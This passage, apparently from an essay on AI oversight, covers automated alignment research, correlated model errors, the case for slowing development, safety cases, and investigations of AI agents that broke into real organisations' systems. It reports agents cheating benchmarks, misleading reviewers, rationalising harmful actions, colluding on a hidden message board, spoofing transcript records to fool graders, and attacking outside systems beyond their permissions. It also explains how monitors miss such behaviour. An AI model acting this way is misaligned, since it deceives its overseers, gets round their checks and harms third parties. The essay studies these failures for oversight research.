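It combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. The program rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

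The best methods closed anywhere from 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96%, for reward hacking. In all ten cases, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they did better in nearly all the automated audits.

Anthropic also compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method, though it doesn't regard this as a direct comparison. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. The agents' average counts only the best method from each run, while the human average counts every proposal. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea on deception at only 20%. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150, and the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas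 after seeing a result.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and its winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the audit that produced the final score had also guided Sonnet's search, and it covered only the ten failures. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the experiment didn't test supervision across a wide gap in ability.

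After the cheating in April, Chen and colleagues added several checks. Before each training run, one monitor read the agent's code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the answers of a more capable model. Another compared the code with a short paper the agent had to write before seeing any results, so that the agent couldn't change its explanation afterwards.

After the runs, a monitor checked all 1,601 transcripts, including the chains of thought, reading many in parts because they were too long to read at once. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious transcript in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that noise might raise its score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some transcripts fell into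 more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and none produced a method that Anthropic reported.

The true number could be higher. Assuming the monitor raised no false alarms, about 49 transcripts contained cheating if it caught 80% of cases, and about 195 did if it caught 20%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal bad intentions in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

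### Research without a score

Carlsmith's essay helps explain how far these results might extend. He sorts research by how people judge it. In measurable research, which he calls "number-go-up", they ask whether a score improved. In ordinary science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, which hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics have settled many of them. In conceptual research, people have to judge an idea by thinking about it, because they can't rely on experiments or mathematics. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have found it much harder to agree that they are making progress.

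Some questions in alignment research can be answered by measurement, such as whether a training method lowers a deception score. Others are scientific, such as why a model behaved deceptively in an experiment. Still others are largely conceptual, such as whether a safety argument would still hold for a model far more capable than any that exists.

Both of Anthropic's studies involved research with measurable results. Chen and colleagues note that their agents had nothing to work towards when a failure was too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on ordinary science, and the agents did excellent engineering but drew poor conclusions from it. So agents that are very good at raising a score can still be poor at ordinary science, even before conceptual questions arise.

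Carlsmith is nonetheless fairly optimistic. He thinks people judge ordinary science well enough to automate that part of alignment research, and that automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on debate, interpretability and the study of generalisation, which would help people judge conceptual research. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, because they can't automate product design or cancer research without it. But these solutions could come too late if companies automate AI development first. Companies can also usually recover from mistakes elsewhere, such as a failed training run, but they might not get a second chance after a flaw in the safety case for a dangerous model.

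Hubinger calls handing alignment research to AI systems "a very good plan" but doesn't want people to rely on it alone. He expects automation to be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arise. Making the AI researcher trustworthy might require solving some of those problems. People who haven't worked on them won't know what they are trying to automate, or be able to tell the AI researcher how well it is doing. If companies are racing one another, there may not be enough time at the end to do everything.

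Leike also expects a gradual change, but he finds it reassuring because developers can adjust their safeguards as models take over more of the work. Both views could be right for a while. The disagreement matters most if models become much more capable before anyone can check the fuzzy parts of the models' research.

### When AI researchers share their mistakes

Science can survive bad judgement by individual scientists because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argues that this protection disappears if one model, or a few closely related ones, does all the research. The commenter adds that developers can't separate the fuzzy judgements from the rest of the work and check only those, because even writing code or choosing what to plot involves dozens of them. Errors of judgement may also become more common as models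 move beyond work people have already done, since they will have fewer human examples to learn from.

Bowkis and colleagues develop the objection for safety assessments, in which developers combine many pieces of research to estimate whether the next model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and ten studies then find nothing wrong. Each study would always clear a safe model and would clear an unsafe one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%.

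Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would clear the model whatever it was like. An unsafe model would then pass all ten with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

and the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%. That is more than ninety times the earlier figure, although no study reported its own result wrongly. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would leave it at 9%.

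Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues mention the nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible ether. But copies of a model also share weights and training data. Human approval shapes their training as well, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments reveal such errors. In alignment, people might discover that a safety assessment was overconfident only after they have released a dangerous model.

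Blind spots could also pass from one generation of models to the next. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares this to the game of telephone, in which "check your work carefully" might turn into "make your work look carefully checked".

There is some evidence that models do make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an existing measure of how often two models are right or wrong together:

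k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they do so on 94%, k is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.67. They are then both wrong on 7% of questions, instead of the 1% expected by chance. Having one model check the other's work therefore removes less than a third of the errors.

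Goel and colleagues used a more detailed version that also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how confident it is. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. The judges were open models from 2024, so the pattern may have changed since.

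In April, Anthropic's agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress when they didn't have separate starting points. In August, 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the monitor in the August study, so the monitor could have missed any cheating that the agent didn't recognise as cheating.

The simplest remedy is variety. Different starting points worked well in April, and a developer could also use models from several companies. But nine agents can try nine methods and all misread the results in the same way, so varied ideas don't guarantee independent errors. Running many replications, as Leike suggests, has the same limit, since it removes chance errors but not ones that every copy of the model makes.

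Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix works, so no fallible person has to judge it. That is a good answer for the failures they studied, although a language model grades the results on some of those benchmarks. It doesn't apply to deciding whether the benchmarks together show that a model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to make that decision easier. An AI system could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that another system can predict the rest of the findings from them. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about, though they would have to trust the system that did the condensing. Researchers could also test AI systems on finished projects whose results came out after the systems' training data ended, or on questions that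 experts can answer but the reviewers can't.

Another of their proposals applies the planted-flaw test to a whole body of research. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. The experiment would show which errors people and models miss when working together, at least among those the first team thought to hide.

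## The view that no replacement is ready and development should slow

Supporters of each oversight method proposed so far admit that it has gaps. Some researchers conclude that developers should make models more capable no faster than they improve oversight, and that developers are currently moving too quickly. Several of these researchers work for, or help govern, the companies they want to slow down.

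In his Hinton Lectures, given publicly in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano called the available fixes "promising but partial" and said that developers may need to slow down or stop on their current path. Christiano helped invent RLHF and runs the Alignment Research Center. He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but he speaks here only for himself.

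### Why penalties can produce subtler cheating

Christiano's argument starts with training. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, the podcast that republished the lectures, current methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A model trains on 1,000 tasks, and on 30 of them a faulty grader rejects honest work and accepts a cheat. A model that always works honestly scores 970, while one that cheats on the faulty tasks scores 1,000. The developer then adds a monitor that notices the cheating on 20 of the 30 tasks and deducts nine points each time. Cheating on all 30 now scores

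1,000 − (20 × 9) = 820

But cheating only on the ten tasks where the monitor detects nothing scores 980, which is still more than honest work scores. A bigger penalty wouldn't help, because it would never apply to those ten tasks.

Repairing the ten graders would help if someone could identify them. In *Paul Christiano*, an introduction to a podcast interview, Patel (2026) writes that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to work for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he puts his own organisation's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

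Those odds are for each approach alone, so they don't imply that they will all fail. If four independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be an 87% chance that at least one worked. But the approaches probably aren't independent, since many rely on people or models recognising good work. Developers would also need to know which of the four had worked before relying on it.

### Why slow down before the danger is clear

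Christiano doubts that developers who waited for oversight to visibly fail would notice in time to stop. He told BetaKit that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so people will depend on AI systems to review other AI systems. In the interview with Patel, he said that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

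Noticing a problem also does little good if the developer can't stop. If someone steals a dangerous model that its developer is holding back, the developer no longer controls what happens to it. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, partly so that they can still pause later, when it matters more.

### What existing methods can do

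Samuel Marks leads scalable oversight research at Anthropic. In a personal statement from September 2026, quoted in full in *Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that developers have methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that can "robustly align them". To the extent that there is a plan, he said, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they align their successors better than people can align today's models.

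Marks said that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down and work out how to build AI more safely. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. The letter asks for the means to slow automated AI development, which is weaker than asking for an immediate slowdown.

Pachocki's account of alignment training helps explain why it only nudges models' behaviour. One method rewards a model for acting on written principles. It works well on average but depends on which situations come up in training. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, for example, they respected a ban on manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other rules. The other method builds on the good behaviour a model has picked up from human writing. Intensive training on difficult goals can weaken that behaviour, because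 the model may learn to use respectable-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how either kind of training will generalise, so Pachocki thinks the ability to test alignment is arguably more important now than the training methods. Because chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

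He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants companies' voluntary safety commitments to become compulsory thresholds for further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until those exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also wants OpenAI to keep building an automated AI researcher, so he is arguing for a slower version of the company's plan.

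### What a developer would have to show

A developer needs some way to show that it has met a threshold. One candidate is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

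A safety case requires a developer to argue convincingly that its system is safe before continuing, so an inconclusive test should stop development. The same test would let the developer continue if it had to stop only when someone found a problem. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

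On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and the investigation of incidents.

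The technical part relies on three kinds of protection. Alignment training should make the model unlikely to misbehave. If it misbehaves anyway, containment should keep it from reaching anything important, and monitoring should alert people in time to stop it. The table draws on accounts of the guidelines in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and, for the final decision, IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

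| What the developer has to show | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward cheating | AI agents and people review the training tasks, and automated graders penalise exploits |
| The model isn't behaving well only because it recognises tests | Measurements of evaluation awareness, with limits that block progress |
| The model can't get out of its test environment | Versions of the model saved during training try to break out |
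| Somebody will learn of misbehaviour in time | Automated monitors alert an on-call person, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds |
| Investigators can trust the records | Storage that nobody can edit afterwards |
| The whole argument is good enough | Several senior leaders, each with a veto |

People make the final decision, but nearly all the evidence reaches them through automated systems. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August works similarly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. People see likely violations of critical security boundaries and have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing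 cost of whatever it monitors.

The amount of work this leaves for people depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a month, 50 of them seriously bad, and its monitors catch 95% of those. If the monitors also flag one good session in 1,000, people get about 35 alerts a day, which take at most 17 hours in total to check. If they flag one in 100, people get about 335 alerts a day, which could take 21 reviewers working full eight-hour shifts. A company under pressure to finish a run could reduce that workload by making the monitors less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the seriously bad sessions.

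The leaders with vetoes face a different difficulty, because the team running the training prepares the argument they read. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis of a similar problem in code review, where reviewers who read an agent's own account of its work tend to accept its stated intentions. To encourage the team to be candid, OpenAI's guidelines hold the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

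A safety case for training also has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. Even if the version saved halfway through a run fails to escape, the final version may succeed. The developer can keep testing during the run, but each test covers only the model at that point in training.

### Which claim bears the weight

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It adds that during training OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so the company depends more on isolating and monitoring the model. OpenAI now thinks developers should train leading models without live internet access.

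Isolating the model makes the safety case easier to write. Developers can test whether a model can reach the internet, and they have OpenAI's strongest models trying to do so. Establishing whether the model has good motives is much harder. But isolation can't make up for missing evidence of alignment once the model leaves the test environment and starts work on, for example, a biologist's files. OpenAI accepts that it must rely more on alignment and system controls at that stage, and its September guidelines cover only training. A company could therefore have a sound case for finishing a training run and still not know whether it could ever let anyone use the resulting model.

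In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz supports the proposal but isn't sure the safeguards would be enough. He writes that OpenAI would be far ahead of where it is today if it fully put them into practice.

### The case against slowing

People who oppose a slowdown point out that alignment has been improving along with capability. Leike reported this for 2025 models, and Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, though he thinks a lot will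 break once models far exceed human ability.

A related argument is that each aligned model can help align the next, slightly more capable one. A contributor to *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* finds it plausible that this happens during training, but wouldn't cut back on alignment work because of it. Whether the process keeps models aligned depends heavily on how many failures people catch. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of going wrong, and any uncaught failure carries over to every later generation. If people catch no failures, the chance of still having an aligned model after ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they catch and fix nine out of ten, it is about 95%. People who agree on the 5% could therefore still disagree about whether to slow development, because they expect different shares of failures to be caught.

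OpenAI's next model broke the upward trend, which shows that improvement isn't guaranteed. Less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without permission. Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on developers finding failures and holding models back, and OpenAI did both here. But this case offers little evidence about failures that the tests don't detect.

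Another objection is that a company that slows down alone may just lose its lead to a rival. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival pauses for six months, the rival catches up halfway through and leads for the remaining three. If the rival oversees its models less carefully, the pause leaves the most capable model with worse oversight. Rodriguez argues that this is why no company wants to go first, and notes that OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano also sees risks in holding back AI systems while others use them.

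The objection is strongest against a long pause by one company and weakest against a joint slowdown that outsiders can verify. Its strength also depends on the size of the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up, even during a substantial pause, but agrees that theft of a model could be a much bigger problem.

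The objection to slowing development that bears most directly on oversight is that researchers may need better models to build better oversight. Pachocki says progress on alignment has generally been linked to progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only when models began to reason in text. He also thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's dangerous AI.

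But the same advances create new work for overseers, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers can also do a lot with the models they already have. In Anthropic's August study, Claude agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, and pausing the training of stronger models wouldn't have prevented that work. The objection is stronger for tasks that current models do badly, such as judging whether a research idea is good.

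### What each side could accept as evidence

In August, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. It said it would first use smaller runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Someone who shares Pachocki's view should be willing to speed up again if monitors reliably catch misbehaviour by models as capable as the ones in training, including models that try to hide it. Good behaviour shouldn't count for much when the model recognises that it is being tested.

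Christiano also wants evidence that companies can act on what they find. A developer could provide part of this evidence by asking outside experts to try to steal a model and showing that they failed. That would not show whether the developer could tell that the model was dangerous.

People who would continue development expect some failures, so a bad test result alone wouldn't change their minds. Their case depends on finding those failures early and on progress staying gradual. They should become more worried if a serious flaw had survived several generations of testing, or if a new model were suddenly much more capable than the last. In the interview that Mowshowitz discusses, Christiano says that data from Anthropic and METR are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in the past six to twelve months. Progress could still be gradual at that pace, but developers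 would have less time to learn from each model before the next one arrives.

Planted flaws could give both sides a common measure. Researchers would hide comparable flaws in each new generation of models and record what share their best tools found. If the share fell from 80% to 60% over three generations, oversight would be falling behind on at least those flaws, even if each model looked better behaved than the last. If the share rose, the case for slowing would be weaker. Both sides would still have to agree that the planted flaws were hard enough to find and that natural flaws wouldn't be much harder.

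## Has human review already been outrun?

Hubinger claimed in November 2025 that people could still understand models by reading what they did. Two investigations from 2026 offer a practical test. In both, AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems while taking security tests. The developer found out afterwards, and people had to work out from the transcripts what had happened and why.

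Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. Each began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it with access. The other investigation, by METR, covers the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

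### Finding seven runs among millions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. They involved six runs, because four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company. By the spot-check formula, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six runs. For a 95% chance of reading at least one of the six, the reviewer would have needed to read about 55,000 transcripts.

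Anthropic was in a hurry to disclose what it found, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

That run wasn't hard to understand. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outside organisation's system. Anyone watching would have seen it trying to stop, yet the incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

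Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

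This is only moderately reassuring. A search that catches 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first scan also looked only for internet access, so it would have missed a fault inside a closed environment, such as a biology agent dropping samples.

Less serious cases came to light in October. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on random web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which they flagged as spam. Claude Mythos 5, trying to work out where a photo was taken, found access tokens for a government map and used them to query the map's server directly. People can understand the false tip without an expert's help, but someone had to find it first.

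### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to anything worse. The models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

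By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on with the task. At one point the model noted that a website "smells like the REAL internet", and one action later was fairly confident the site was simulated. The company says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

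An honest mistake and a convenient one can produce much the same text, so the investigators needed methods that didn't rely on the model's own account. In one, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without its context, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment at only 1% of its actions.

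The comparison is slightly biased against Mythos 5, because the investigators asked the copies a direct question that the original model often didn't address. Another incident allows a fairer comparison. An unreleased research model spent a long stretch deliberately testing whether the internet was real. It judged that 31% of its evidence from that stretch pointed to a real system, while a fresh copy judged that 66% did.

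The investigators also cut the transcript at different points, added a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package was published, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing. Telling the model that its answer was a private note raised the rate from 13% to 27%. The wording of the questions also affected the answers, so any one answer is hard to rely on.

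### Rerunning a transcript from an edited point

Follow-up questions still depend on what the model says about itself. Resampling tests what it does:

1. The investigators choose a point in the transcript, such as the one just before a harmful decision.
2. They change something the model has seen. For example, they add details to a tool result that make a website look more real.
3. The model continues from there many times. If it needs more tool results, another model imitates them.
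4. A grading model counts how often the harmful action follows, with and without the change.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted as it did only because it thought the internet was simulated, the added evidence should have made it more cautious.

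The model's belief still mattered when the evidence was explicit. When a line in the tool output stated that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation was therefore partly right but too generous, since the model mostly stopped when it was certain but not when it was in doubt.

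Resampling also showed that an instruction could quickly become less effective. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

A transcript records only one of the ways a run could have gone. In the research model's transcript, the model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, though it might have stopped later. The transcript alone made the model look much more careful about real targets than it was.

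For Opus 4.7, reading had given roughly the right answer. The model wrote that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The reruns supported this:

| Change to the transcript | Share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access wasn't permitted | 23% |
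| An explicit message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of what remained after the notice was reading pages or data rather than anything destructive.

These experiments have limits too. The simulated tool results aren't perfect, and a model that continues from the middle of a harmful run may be following the earlier pattern. Language models also did much of the grading, and people couldn't check every grade. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts, since a grader that is too harsh or too lenient will usually err the same way on both.

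The investigators also examined the models' activations. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of them, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real, although the model's text showed no doubt that it was simulated. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found slightly more signs of words like "perhaps" when the model called the environment simulated.

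But the first tool sometimes makes things up, and the second only scores single words. Anthropic treats the results as weak support for what the other methods suggested. It still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most practice at interpreting them. Hubinger hopes that looking inside the model will take over as behaviour gets harder to judge, but here it provided the least certain evidence.

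### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads finished transcripts, including the chain of thought, for signs of sabotage and unusual recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the situation as having no real stakes. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50% of them.

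Baker and colleagues had found the opposite, probably because the model they studied wrote that it was cheating, while Mythos 5 wrote an excuse.

Removing the chain of thought from every transcript wouldn't solve the problem, because the monitor missed the research model's incident without it. The monitor probably caught that incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and review whatever either run flags. That would have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms.

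Other monitors would have done better with Mythos 5. The classifiers that stop users from using Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. But because they block that kind of task, a developer can't leave them on while testing a model's ability to carry out attacks. The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic approval judges each action separately. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because its instructions allow normal activity in these exercises.

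Anthropic reports that its newest monitors, which can halt a run in progress, catch these behaviours reliably. The company had recently built them to detect agents leaving their test environments, so these incidents are close to a best case for the monitors.

Automated audits before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of a real and a simulated internet and could not be solved within the rules. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, so the problem was easy to reproduce once somebody knew what to test. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Before doing so, these two models always wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result is hard to interpret.

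Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and other transcripts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic concerns how much AI is accelerating the company's research and is separate from that investigation.

### Reading what 1,200 agents wrote

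Anthropic's incidents each involved one agent working alone. The Hugging Face attack was much harder to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark, many with tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the benchmark's scoring. About 700 of them joined the attack.

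People had an early chance to notice what the agents were doing. On 4 July, the volume of the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software library, and OpenAI paused a number of tests while it investigated and fixed a security flaw. It also replaced the library's server, which erased an earlier message board. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

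Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection left gaps, so OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts containing the message board's address. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts.

To estimate how much was still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were missing pieces, so the records covered only a little over 90% of what agents did there.

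The investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to finish them. Instead, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts and selected passages for the investigators to read, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

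The analysis agents wrote over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the studied agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the agent analyzing it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, thought the first might have been too harsh.

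METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expects that other errors remain. Sol had also been one of the models on the message board, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed.

The investigators had some trouble with the text even when they read it themselves. Many messages were strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding conversation. For much of the investigation, METR thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It learned on its third visit that this was an agent's name, usually for one that had organised much of the work.

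The records weren't fully reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents made the record show one command while a different one ran. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". METR can't rule out subtler ones. The agents seem to have wanted to fool an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, which is a large part of why the investigation was possible.

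METR couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, so it couldn't do the kind of resampling that changed Anthropic's mind. It doesn't know why many of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI investigated the safeguards itself.

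OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except in cases it marks. In the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter argues that the report shouldn't be called independent because OpenAI controls both the text and future access. Another objects to using a model to investigate its own misbehaviour, which would fail badly if the models were working together against their overseers.

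### What kind of failure this was

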